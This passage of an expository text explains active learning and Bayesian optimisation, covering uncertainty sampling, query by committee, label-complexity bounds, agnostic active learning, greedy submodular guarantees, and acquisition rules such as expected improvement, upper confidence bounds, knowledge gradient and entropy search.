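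Choosing examples also distorts the mixture model's estimate of which inputs are common. Correcting for this took about half the fitting time and made no appreciable difference on the problems tested.

Locally weighted regression keeps all the data and fits a new straight line for each prediction. To predict at $x$, it gives stored example $i$ the weight $e^{-k(x - x_i)^2}$, so that nearby examples count most. The setting $k$ controls how local the fit is. A very narrow fit uses few examples, while a very wide one includes regions where the function bends away from the line. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan chose the $k$ that gave the lowest estimated variance. To score a candidate, the program calculates the weight it would have at each reference input and updates the averages and spreads used to compute the line there, again by exact formulas.

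They tested both models on a toy robot arm with two joints, where the learner had to predict the tip's position from the joint angles. The angles were noisy, which breaks the assumption of bell-shaped errors in the outcome. At each step the learner scored 64 random candidates against 64 reference inputs. The passive baseline was the same model trained on random angles. With 60 clouds, averaged over ten runs of up to 500 examples, the active learner's squared error was consistently a third of the baseline's. They had tuned the mixture's settings on random data and reused them for the active learner, so the tuning, if anything, favoured the baseline.

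Squared error improved more than estimated variance did, although the method targets only variance. Either the chosen examples also reduced bias, or the model's estimate of its own variance was rough. Locally weighted regression also did significantly better with chosen data than with random data, and it outperformed both the mixture and the neural networks from Cohn's earlier work on the same arm.

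The conference version compared the variance rule for locally weighted regression with random choice and three other rules. One chose examples where the output was most sensitive to new data, one tried to reduce bias, and one chose examples where the data were thinnest. Over 15 runs, the variance rule beat them all. After 50 random examples, most of 100 candidates would have reduced the variance very little, and the rule correctly identified the few that would help.

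The calculations were fast enough to run on a workstation of the time. With 100 examples stored, locally weighted regression took about 0.3 seconds to choose one query. The mixture took about 5 seconds to score the candidates and 9 to refit. All this evidence comes from one simulated problem with two inputs. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan also warned that ignoring bias could cause significant errors wherever the bias is not small.

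### Asking about the least certain example

Many learners use a much simpler rule, which needs only a classifier that gives a probability with each answer. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, named it uncertainty sampling:

1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Apply it to every unlabelled example in the pool.
3. Have a person label the few examples whose probability is closest to 0.5.
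4. Retrain on all the labels, and return to the second step for as long as the person is willing.

They wanted to classify texts when only a tiny proportion belong to the category of interest. If one text in a thousand is relevant, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. Their data were the titles of 371,454 Associated Press news items, with ten categories that each covered between 0.07% and 0.5% of the items. Each run began with three relevant titles and then added 996 labels, four at a time. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on random samples of many sizes and on the titles it rated most likely to be relevant, a method they called relevance sampling.

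They scored each classifier on separate titles with the F-measure, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the relevant titles and includes few irrelevant ones. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Category | Uncertainty sampling, 999 labels | Relevance sampling, 999 labels | All 319,463 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| nielsens | 0.801 | 0.567 | 0.741 |
| burma | 0.653 | 0.201 | 0.464 |
| bonds | 0.636 | 0.541 | 0.509 |
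| quayle | 0.386 | 0.140 | 0.493 |
| tickertalk | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.047 |

In most categories, random sampling needed at least 100,000 labels to match the results of uncertainty sampling with fewer than 1,000, and in some cases the ratio reached 500. That figure overstates the method's advantage, because the classifier must have been using large training sets badly. In six of the ten categories, it did better with 999 chosen labels than with the entire training set. Lewis and Gale suspected that it kept too many words as features. The results also varied from run to run, and an unrepresentative starting set could considerably delay the search for relevant titles. The person labeling could not tell from the labels when to stop, because a chosen sample does not give an ordinary estimate of accuracy.

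### Noisy examples and committees

Uncertainty sampling treats a probability near 0.5 the same way whether the learner has not yet found out what the label is or the label itself is close to a coin toss, like the broken test's reading.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 texts in two groups of 500. Annotators label the texts in group A more or less at random, and the learner's model already accounts for this, giving each text a 0.5 probability of being relevant. The texts in group B all have the same label, but the learner has not seen any of them, and its model gives a 0.6 probability that all are relevant and 0.4 that none are. Uncertainty sampling selects a text from A. The label doesn't change the estimates, so the method keeps selecting from A, possibly for a hundred labels. The learner can expect to misclassify 250 texts in A whatever it does, and 200 in B if it predicts "relevant". A single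 label from B would reduce the 200 to zero. Random selection does far better here, since it has a 97% chance of picking at least one text from B within five labels.

In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky instead selected inputs on which models disagree. Their learner draws a committee of an even number of models at random from all those that fit every label so far. It finds an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, requests the label, discards the models that got it wrong, and draws a new committee. With noise-free labels, an input that evenly divides all the remaining models gives one full bit of information, because either answer eliminates half of them. The committee's vote is an estimate of how the whole set of models divides, which is usually impossible to calculate.

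A committee of ten models then classifies the two groups of texts. For the texts in A, every model gives "relevant" a probability of 0.5. For the texts in B, six models give it a probability near 1 and four give it a probability near 0.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "relevant" | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Entropy of that average (bits) | 1 | 0.971 |
| Average entropy of the members' own predictions (bits) | 1 | 0 |
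| Difference: information from one label (bits) | 0 | 0.971 |

The difference in the last row is the second form of expected information gain, the form BALD uses, with the committee standing in for the full set of plausible models. Using this measure, the learner chooses B, where the first label resolves the committee's disagreement.

This works only if the members output probabilities. If two members give a noisy text a 0.49 and a 0.51 probability of "yes" but each outputs only its more likely label, they appear to disagree completely, even though the label would provide only about 0.0003 bits by the calculation in the table. The original method compared votes, which was safe because Seung and colleagues considered only problems without noise.

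They calculated how fast a committee learns in two such toy problems: guessing a number from answers of "higher" or "lower", and learning a linear classifier from examples labelled by another linear classifier. With random inputs, each label becomes less informative as the learner improves, and the error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of labels. With a committee, the information per label levels off above zero, and the error falls exponentially. But the committee's members disagree less often as they improve, so each time the error halves, the learner has to go through about twice as many unlabelled inputs to find the next one worth asking about.

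## How many measurements a good choice can save

The error of the committee that Seung and colleagues analysed fell exponentially as the number of labels grew. Active learning can save that much labelling on some problems but almost none on others.

Finding a cut-off is the simplest problem in which choosing measurements well saves many of them. Suppose samples of a material survive any load below some unknown value between 0 and 1,000 newtons and crack at any load above it. An engineer wants to know the value to within 1 newton. A test at 500 newtons shows which half of the range contains the cut-off, and a test in the middle of that half narrows the range to 250 newtons. Each further test halves the range again, so ten tests are enough, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. If the engineer picks loads at random, it takes about 1,000 tests before the nearest tested load on each side is, on average,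 1 newton from the cut-off, because earlier tests already imply the results of nearly all the others.

No method can guarantee finding the right one of a thousand equally likely positions with fewer than ten yes-or-no measurements, because the positions have an entropy of 9.97 bits and each measurement supplies at most 1 bit.

To learn a cut-off with error rate $\varepsilon$, a passive learner needs about $1/\varepsilon$ labels, while an active learner that halves the remaining range with each label needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. Halving the error again doubles the number of labels the passive learner needs, but the active learner needs only one more. As Dasgupta explains in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), the active learner can do this without inventing its own queries. It can draw about $1/\varepsilon$ unlabelled examples, sort them and search by halving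 the sorted list.

### When nearly every answer is the same

Now suppose a machine part resonates only within a band 1 hertz wide, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 hertz, and each test shows only whether it resonates at one frequency. Divide the range into 1,000 slots of 1 hertz. The starting uncertainty is again 9.97 bits, but the first test has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing, whichever slot the engineer picks. Its expected information gain is 0.011 bits, compared with 1 bit for the first test of the load. As in the search for Angluin's single string of binary digits, each unsuccessful test eliminates only one possibility, so the search takes about 500 tests on average and 999 at worst, regardless of the order in which the engineer tests the slots.

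Dasgupta proved this in general. If many hypotheses each differ from a central one on a separate patch of inputs, each query can rule out only one of them, and $N$ such hypotheses can require $N$ labels, however much unlabelled data the learner has. Wang and Dughmi (2026) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that being free to invent queries doesn't help with intervals either. The problem is hard because a test outside the band doesn't indicate where the band is. It would be much easier if vibration grew gradually near the resonance and the engineer could measure its strength.

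The number of tests needed also depends on the true answer. If the band is 100 hertz wide, about ten random tests will hit it, and halving then finds each edge in about ten more, for a total near 30. The narrow band takes many more tests because of the last 0.1% of accuracy, since a learner that predicts "no resonance" everywhere is already right for 99.9% of frequencies. That prediction is useless, however, to someone trying to find the band.

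Linear classifiers in two dimensions have the same weakness. If the inputs lie on a circle, a straight line can cut off any small arc, and finding that arc is the narrow-band problem. Inventing queries does help here. Wang and Dughmi point out that a learner that can query points off the circle can locate the line by something like halving.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang, 2014) shows which families of hypotheses allow the exponential saving when the learner picks from a pool and the labels contain no errors. The answer depends on the family's star number. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the family contains one hypothesis and, for each input in the set, another hypothesis that gives a different label to that input and no other in the set. If the star number is finite, the number of labels grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but if it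 is infinite, some distribution of inputs and some true hypothesis require on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels. The star number is 2 for a cut-off, because only the inputs immediately on either side can change label alone, and infinite for bands. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) gives a value of $2d$ for rules that put a cut-off on one of $d$ measured quantities.

### Linear separators on friendlier data

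Linear classifiers have an infinite star number in two or more dimensions, but that describes the worst distribution of inputs. If the inputs are instead spread uniformly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions and the boundary passes through the centre, every candidate boundary divides the inputs in half, so the learner doesn't have to search for a small region with a different label. Dasgupta reports that about $d \log(d/\varepsilon)$ labels are then enough, against about $d/\varepsilon$ for a passive learner. With ten dimensions and a target error of one in 1,000, the formulas give 92 and 10,000. Both leave out constant multipliers, so they are a better guide to how the counts grow than to their size.

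Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, extends the result far beyond the uniform sphere. For boundaries through the centre in $n$ dimensions, a pool learner needs at most a constant multiple of

$$n \log^3 n \,\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

labels, where $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the user will accept. The count has the same form for every distribution that meets two conditions. No flat slice through the centre may hold a positive share of the inputs, since otherwise arbitrarily small tilts of the boundary could change the labels of that whole share. Every range of directions, counted together with its mirror image, must have some probability of producing an input, so that the learner can eventually find a point close to any query it would like to make. Sharma shows that if either condition fails, some distributions require on the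 order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels.

Saving labels this way requires more unlabelled data. Sharma's method has to search through a number of unlabelled examples that grows exponentially with the dimension, even for the uniform sphere. If the user caps that number in advance, some distribution that meets both conditions will again require $1/\varepsilon$ labels. Dasgupta gave a small example of the same trade-off. The narrow-arc problem becomes easy if a tiny share $\tau$ of the inputs comes from a second circle that every troublesome boundary cuts in half, because the cuts there show where to look on the first circle. But the learner has to go through about $1/\tau$ inputs to find those points.

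### How much of the input space stays in dispute

The selective sampling method of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner queries any input on which the surviving hypotheses disagree. How many labels it needs depends on how quickly that disputed region shrinks. Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the disagreement coefficient, and describes its origins in *Activized Learning* (2011). Let $h^*$ be the best hypothesis and $B(h^*, r)$ the set of hypotheses that differ from it on at most a share $r$ of inputs. Let $\mathrm{DIS}$ be the inputs on which some two members of that set disagree. Then

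$$\theta = \sup_{r > \varepsilon} \frac{P\big(\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))\big)}{r}$$

$\theta$ is the largest factor by which the share of inputs on which the remaining hypotheses disagree can exceed the error of those hypotheses. A cut-off that is wrong on a share $r$ of inputs can lie on either side of the true cut-off, with a share $r$ of inputs between them, so the hypotheses disagree on a share $2r$ and $\theta$ is 2.

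| Problem | Disagreement coefficient |
|---|---|
| Cut-off on a line | 2 |
| Band covering a tenth of the range | 10 |
| Band covering a thousandth of the range, target error one in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Separator through the centre, inputs uniform on a sphere in $d$ dimensions | proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ |

The narrow band has a large $\theta$ because the hypotheses close to it include narrow bands at all other positions, so some of these hypotheses disagree on almost every input. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) gives the $\sqrt{d}$ figure and notes that $\theta$ cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon$. Hanneke and Yang found that the maximum of $\theta$ over all distributions and true hypotheses equals the star number.

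A short calculation shows how $\theta$ enters the label count when the labels are free of errors. Suppose every surviving hypothesis errs on at most a share $r$ of inputs, so that the disputed region covers at most $\theta r$ of them. To halve the error, the learner needs hypotheses that err on at most $r/2$ of all inputs, which is a share $1/(2\theta)$ of the disputed region. A passive learner needs about $d$ divided by the target error, where $d$ now stands for the flexibility of the family, technically its VC dimension. So about $2\theta d$ random labels from the region are enough. That number stays the same at every stage, however small $r$ has become, and there are $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ stages. The total is about

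$$2\,\theta\, d \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

apart from smaller logarithmic factors, in line with the bound in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014). For the load test, with $d = 1$ and $\theta = 2$, this comes to about 40 labels. That is four times as many as halving needs, because selective sampling picks anywhere in the disputed region instead of the middle. For the narrow band, it comes to more labels than a passive learner needs. Hanneke acknowledges that methods of this kind are sometimes wasteful, but finds their bounds surprisingly good for such simple rules.

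### When no hypothesis is perfect

All these results assume that some hypothesis in the family fits every label. Halving is fragile without that assumption, because one wrong reading discards the half of the remaining candidates that contains the answer. If each of the engineer's ten readings independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong in about 40% of searches.

Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, gave the first method that tolerates any kind of noise, including labels that no hypothesis in the family could reproduce. They call it A², for "agnostic active". It works in rounds:

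1. Find the region where the surviving hypotheses disagree.
2. Draw random examples from that region and buy their labels.
3. For each hypothesis, calculate an upper and a lower limit on its error rate in the region, wide enough to hold for all hypotheses at once with high probability.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose lower limit is above the smallest upper limit.
5. If the region has shrunk to half its size or less, start a new round. Otherwise, enlarge the sample and repeat from step 3.
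6. Stop when the best hypothesis that could remain can be better than the chosen one by at most $\varepsilon$ over all inputs.

A² compares hypotheses by their error rates over a sample, so one wrong label can't eliminate the best one. It needs labels only where the surviving hypotheses disagree, since everywhere else they make the same predictions and so the same mistakes. For most families, keeping track of every surviving hypothesis is impractical, so A² mainly shows what is possible. In the worst case, it uses roughly twice as many labels as a passive learner needs under the same limits.

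How much active learning saves depends on $\eta$, the error rate of the best hypothesis. The learner's error rate has to be within $\varepsilon$ of $\eta$. For learning a cut-off, Balcan and colleagues proved that the A² algorithm still needs only a number of labels logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$ if $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/16$, but needs about $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ if $\eta$ is above $\varepsilon$. Matti Kääriäinen had already proved that every active learner needs about that many labels in the worst case.

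The exponential saving ends there because the remaining labels can be close to coin tosses. Once A² has narrowed the disputed region to a share of inputs around $\eta$, all the noise may be inside it. Two hypotheses whose overall errors differ by $\varepsilon$ then differ by only about $\varepsilon/\eta$ within the region. Detecting a bias of size $b$ in a coin takes about $1/b^2$ tosses, so telling the hypotheses apart takes about $(\eta/\varepsilon)^2$ labels. With a best error of 5%, getting within 1 percentage point of it takes on the order of 25 labels, and getting within 0.1 percentage points takes 2,500.

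Choosing still helps, since only about one random example in 20 falls in a region that covers 5% of inputs. A passive learner would therefore need around 50,000 labels to get within 0.1%. For a cut-off, active learning reduces the number of labels by a factor of $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the best error. For other families, older analyses multiplied the active learner's count by $\theta$ or a similar factor, so with a best error of 5%, a $\theta$ of 20 cancelled the saving. Hanneke's *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) removed that factor from the leading term, which dominates the count when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\eta$. With enough noise and a strict enough target, active learning therefore reduces the count for every family by a factor of about $1/\eta$. The narrow band in the noise-free case doesn't get this saving, because the count for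 such families must include a term of about $1/\varepsilon$, which dominates when $\eta$ is small.

Relaxing the task can restore the exponential saving. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) lets the classifier decline to answer, and counts each refusal as slightly less error than a random guess. The number of labels then grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whatever the noise, because the learner no longer has to work out which label is more likely when the two are almost equally likely. The algorithm declines only on inputs of this kind.

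### Why greedy choice is often good enough

These results concern how many labels the best strategy needs, but finding the best strategy for a whole budget is usually intractable. Most working systems instead use greedy selection, which scores each design for the next step alone. Greedy selection has a performance guarantee if measurements have diminishing returns.

Let $f(A)$ be the value of a set of measurements $A$, for example the area that a set of sensors covers. The function $f$ is submodular if adding a measurement $e$ to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

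$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B) \qquad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } e \notin B$$

The second run of test A on the even-odds device adds less information than the first. The value of the runs for the owner's decision does not diminish in this way, because the first run is worth nothing on its own.

In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that if $f$ is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when a measurement is added, greedy selection of $k$ measurements achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. For the proof, let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the value of the best set of $k$ measurements and $A_i$ the greedy set after $i$ steps.

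1. Adding the whole of the best set to $A_i$ would bring the value to at least $\mathrm{OPT}$.
2. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding its $k$ members to $A_i$ separately sum to at least $\mathrm{OPT} - f(A_i)$.
3. At least one of these members therefore offers a gain of at least $1/k$ of that gap.
4. The greedy rule takes the largest gain available, so it closes at least $1/k$ of the gap.

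After $k$ steps, the gap is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{k} \mathrm{OPT} \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{OPT}}{e}$$

With ten measurements, the bracketed term is 0.349, so greedy selection achieves at least 65% of the best possible value. Uriel Feige later showed that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than $1 - 1/e$ for all such problems unless P = NP.

The proof covers fixed plans. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended it to experimenters who see each outcome before choosing again. Let $\psi$ be the record of designs and outcomes so far, and $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ the expected gain from running $e$ next. The objective is adaptive submodular if

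$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) \;\ge\; \Delta(e \mid \psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ contains everything in $\psi$ and possibly more. The expected gain from a design must never rise, whatever the outcomes of other designs turn out to be. If it also never falls below zero, a greedy policy that runs $k$ designs achieves at least 63% of the expected value of the best adaptive policy with the same budget.

If the labels contain no errors, one objective that qualifies is the total prior probability of the hypotheses they have ruled out. For yes-or-no labels, the greedy rule is then to ask about the input that splits the remaining probability most evenly, which for a cut-off means halving. Greedy selection may need 999 tests for the narrow band, but the same guarantee holds there because the best policy does no better. The guarantee is weaker if the aim is to reach a fixed target in as few tests as possible.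 Greedy selection can then need more tests than the best policy by a factor that grows like the square of a logarithm.

Diminishing returns also reduce computation. Since a design's expected gain can only fall, its earlier score is an upper limit on its current one. A program can rescore the most promising design and, if the new score still beats the old scores of all the others, run that design without rescoring the rest. On two sensor problems, this made Golovin and Krause's program 4 to 40 times faster. The guarantee degrades gradually when the scores are only approximate. A policy whose choices always have at least half the best available gain is still guaranteed at least 39% of the optimum.

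Expected information gain meets the fixed-plan condition if the outcomes are independent once the hypothesis is known, as in repeated runs of test A. This is because its second form is the entropy of the outcomes, which has diminishing returns, minus a noise term that adds up across measurements. But it can fail the adaptive condition. In the batch where one device in a hundred is faulty, a first run of test A gives an expected 0.025 bits. If the result is "faulty", the probability of a fault rises to 8%, and a second run gives an expected 0.181 bits, about seven times as much. Averaged over both possible first results, the second run gives 0.022 bits, less than the first, as the fixed-plan condition requires. Worse failures occur when several outcomes are informative only in combination, and greedy selection can then do very badly.

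Theorists have weakened the condition to cover some of these cases. The submodularity ratio $\gamma$ is the sum of the gains from measurements taken separately divided by the gain from taking them together, minimized over all sets. With diminishing returns it is 1. If it is lower, each greedy step closes at least $\gamma/k$ of the remaining gap, and the guarantee becomes $1 - e^{-\gamma}$, or 39% when $\gamma$ is one half. *Incremental Submodular Maximization* (2026) cites a proof that no method can do better with a reasonable number of evaluations. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) derives a constant-factor guarantee of this kind for greedy information gain, but only when all measurements cost the same and the plan is fixed in advance. It also explains why the guarantee doesn't carry over to adaptive choice with unequal costs.

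Even with a valid guarantee, greedy selection can leave much more uncertainty or error than the best plan would. If the engineer looking for the cut-off gained only 63% of the ten bits, the remaining range would be about 13 newtons instead of 1. Mussmann (2026) makes the same objection about prediction error in *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning*. If the best plan would reduce the error from 1 to 0.01 and greedy selection reduces it to 0.5, greedy selection achieves about half of the possible reduction but leaves 50 times as much error as the best plan.

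Mussmann therefore bounds the error that remains. For linear regression with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, where the outcomes don't affect which measurement is best, greedy selection leaves at most

$$h_{\max} + 1.58$$

times the error of the best plan. Here $h_{\max}$ is the largest value, over all candidates, of $s^2/\sigma^2$, the prior variance of the prediction divided by the variance of the noise. This is the square of the ratio that determines the information gain of a single bell-shaped measurement. The guarantee is strong if no single measurement can reveal much, and weak if the instrument is very precise compared with what the experimenter already knows. The weakness isn't just an artefact of the proof. In an example with eight candidate measurements and a budget of four, greedy selection leaves 2.2 times the optimal error when $h_{\max}$ is 10, and 20 times when it is 100.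 Mussmann built that example to defeat the greedy rule. On 1,000 random candidates in 20 dimensions, an earlier bound on the error removed stopped giving any information after about ten measurements.

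## Searching for the best option

Mussmann's bound concerns prediction error, but someone looking for the strongest alloy, the best drug dose or the most productive reactor setting only needs to find the best option. Once a region is clearly poor, knowing exactly how poor it is doesn't help, so even an informative measurement there is wasted.

The information rule is poorly suited to finding the best option, as Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) explain in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. If the noise is the same everywhere, the greedy version for a Gaussian process measures wherever the prediction is least certain, regardless of earlier outcomes. The opposite rule, measuring wherever the predicted value is highest, tends to get stuck on a minor peak.

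Bayesian optimisation combines exploration and exploitation in an acquisition function based on a surrogate model. It otherwise follows the usual loop, starting from a few scattered measurements. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes a typical problem in which each evaluation takes hours or costs money, the budget is at most a few hundred evaluations, and the function has no known structure that would make its peak easy to find.

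### A prediction with an uncertainty at every point

The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process. It gives the function's values at any finite set of inputs a joint normal distribution. The user supplies a mean, often a constant, and a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, under which the correlation between values a distance $d$ apart is

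$$\rho = e^{-d^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

The lengthscale $\ell$ determines how quickly the correlation fades.

Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior standard deviation and the lengthscale are both 1, and a noiseless measurement at one input returns 1. At a distance $d$, the prediction has mean $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Half a unit away, the mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation is 0.47. One unit away, they are 0.61 and 0.80. Three units away, they are 0.01 and 1.00, so the measurement has almost no effect.

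With several such measurements, the predicted mean is a smooth curve through every measured point. The uncertainty band around it shrinks to zero width at each measured point and widens between points. If the measurements are noisy, the band narrows at those points but doesn't close. One way to estimate the lengthscale is to choose the value that makes the data most probable.

### Expected improvement

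Suppose one noiseless measurement remains, and afterwards the experimenter must use the best design measured so far. If the best result is $f^*$ and the new one is $f(x)$, the measurement gains $f(x) - f^*$ when that is positive, and otherwise nothing, since the old design is still available. The expected improvement, or EI, is the average of this gain over the surrogate's prediction, a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

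$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \int_{f^*}^{\infty} (f - f^*)\, p(f)\, df$$

Write $f = \mu + \sigma u$, where $u$ is a standard normal variable, and let $Z = (\mu - f^*)/\sigma$. The integral then runs over $u > -Z$ and splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (\mu - f^*)\,\Phi(Z) + \sigma\,\varphi(Z)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and $\Phi(Z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $Z$. The score rises with both the predicted value and the uncertainty.

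Suppose an engineer's strongest alloy so far scores 1.0, and the surrogate makes these predictions for three untested ones:

| Alloy | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 1.0 | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.040 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.5 | 34% | 0.115 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.6 | 7% | 0.018 |

The engineer tests Q first, although its predicted strength is below the current best. P is more likely to beat 1.0, but if it does, the average gain is only 0.08, compared with 0.33 for Q. An older rule, probability of improvement, uses only the fourth column and would choose P. With equal measurement noise, R would yield the most information because its standard deviation is the largest, but it has the lowest EI.

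EI is the most widely used of these scores. According to *Thinking inside the box* (2022), it does well in practice, especially without noise, but other rules do better when measurements are noisy or the function has many peaks. If experiments differ in price, a common variant divides EI by the cost.

EI can also be hard to compute with. For a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it is about $10^{-25}$, and for still less promising candidates a computer rounds it to zero. A program that searches for the peak of EI by climbing its surface then has no slope to follow. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) recommends LogEI, a numerically stable version that works with the logarithm of EI and so ranks candidates in the same order. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) uses LogEI as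 its selection rule, as does the drug-design system in *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026). In that system, EI often rounds to zero late in a project, when the surrogate has learned enough that it predicts only small improvements.

### Upper confidence bounds

Another way to combine the two aims is to score each candidate by a value it could plausibly reach:

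$$\mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

With $\sqrt{\beta} = 2$, alloys P, Q and R score 1.2, 1.8 and 1.3, so the engineer again picks Q. The engineer would pick P if the multiplier $\sqrt{\beta}$ were below 0.5 and R if it were above 7.

Srinivas and colleagues showed how to set $\beta$ so that the rule comes with a guarantee. The regret of one measurement is the gap between the best possible value and the value at the chosen design, and $R_T$ is the sum of these gaps over $T$ measurements. The argument has five steps:

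1. Choose $\beta$ large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every true value stays within $\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma$ of its prediction throughout the search.
2. The chosen design has the highest upper limit, so that limit is at least as high as the upper limit of the best design, and therefore at least as high as the best design's true value.
3. The regret is then at most the width of the chosen design's interval, $2\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma$.
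4. A large regret is therefore possible only at an uncertain design, where a measurement is also very informative.
5. $T$ measurements can yield only a limited amount of information about the function, $\gamma_T$, and this limits the total regret.

With noise variance $\sigma_n^2$ and a prior variance of at most 1, the result is

$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{8\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}{\ln(1 + \sigma_n^{-2})}}$$

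For the squared exponential kernel with $d$ inputs, $\gamma_T$ grows no faster than $(\log T)^{d+1}$, so the average regret per measurement tends to zero. This version of the theorem assumes that the function is a draw from the Gaussian process used to model it. A second version drops that assumption for sufficiently smooth functions but requires a larger $\beta$. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) cites regret bounds of the same order for Thompson sampling, which picks each design with the probability that it is the best.

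The theoretical $\beta$ is conservative. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.1$, the multiplier $\sqrt{\beta}$ starts at 4.4 and reaches 6.2 by the hundredth measurement. Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing $\beta$ by five, which lowers the multipliers to about 2.0 and 2.8. When they searched for the warmest of 46 temperature sensors in a building, their rule and EI did about equally well, and both clearly beat probability of improvement and the rules that used only the mean or only the uncertainty.

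A bound on total regret is most relevant when the result of every trial matters, as when an advertiser pays for each poor advertisement shown. Hennig and Schuler (2011) argue in *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization* that many experimenters, by contrast, can build any number of bad prototypes as long as the final decision is good.

### Measuring to improve the final choice

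EI assumes that the experimenter will end up using a design that has been measured, and that its measured value is exact. The knowledge gradient drops both assumptions. Let $\mu_n^*$ be the highest predicted mean anywhere after $n$ measurements. An experimenter who stopped now, and was willing to use an unmeasured design, would expect to get $\mu_n^*$. The score of a candidate is the expected rise in that number:

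$$\mathrm{KG}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{n+1}^* - \mu_n^* \mid x_{n+1} = x\big]$$

The expected rise in the surrogate's highest mean after a measurement is Raiffa and Schlaifer's expected value of sample information, where the possible actions are the designs one could adopt. A program can estimate it for a candidate by drawing a possible outcome, updating the surrogate as if that outcome had occurred, finding the new highest mean, and averaging the rise over many draws.

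Suppose the engineer can already make an alloy with a known strength of exactly 1.0, and that a second alloy has a predicted mean strength of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The testing machine adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. One test would change the second alloy's predicted mean by an amount with standard deviation $0.3^2/\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.18$, so its knowledge gradient is $0.18 \times 0.399 = 0.072$. The EI formula is based on an exact reading and gives 0.120.

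The knowledge gradient also gives credit to a measurement that improves predictions at points other than the one measured. A test may show that strength is rising steeply in one direction, which raises the highest predicted mean even if the tested alloy is mediocre. Frazier reports only a small advantage over EI in ordinary noise-free problems, but substantial advantages when measurements are noisy, when slopes are also measured, or when cheap approximate experiments are available. The knowledge gradient takes more computation because every simulated outcome requires its own search for the new highest predicted mean.

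Because the score is in units of final value, it can also compare different sources of information. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) describes a program that can either run an experiment or ask an expert which of two designs is better, and chooses whichever offers more value for its cost. On standard test functions, the method did substantially better than experiments alone when the questions cost little, and matched them when the questions cost a lot or the answers were unreliable.

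### Information about the optimum

The expected information gain can also be kept, with a change of target from the whole function to its peak. If $x_*$ is the unknown location of the best design, entropy search scores a candidate by

$$H[p(x_*)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\, H[p(x_* \mid x, y)]$$

Hennig and Schuler argue that an experimenter should measure where they expect to learn most about the optimum, which may not be where they think the optimum is. Exploring a broad region that might contain the optimum can be more useful than exploring a small region where each point is more likely to be the optimum. But neither the distribution of the optimum's location, $x_*$, nor its entropy has a formula, so a program has to approximate both for many candidate measurements and outcomes. *Predictive Entropy Search for Efficient Global Optimization of Black-box Functions* (2014) uses the symmetry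 of mutual information to work with the entropy of the outcome instead, though the method still has to sample possible locations of the optimum.

Wang and Jegelka (2017), in *Max-value Entropy Search for Efficient Bayesian Optimization*, replace the location of the peak with its height, $y_*$, which is a single number however many input variables there are. Their method samples plausible values of $y_*$. For each value, it cuts off the part of the candidate's predicted distribution above $y_*$ and calculates how much entropy this removes. It then averages the results.

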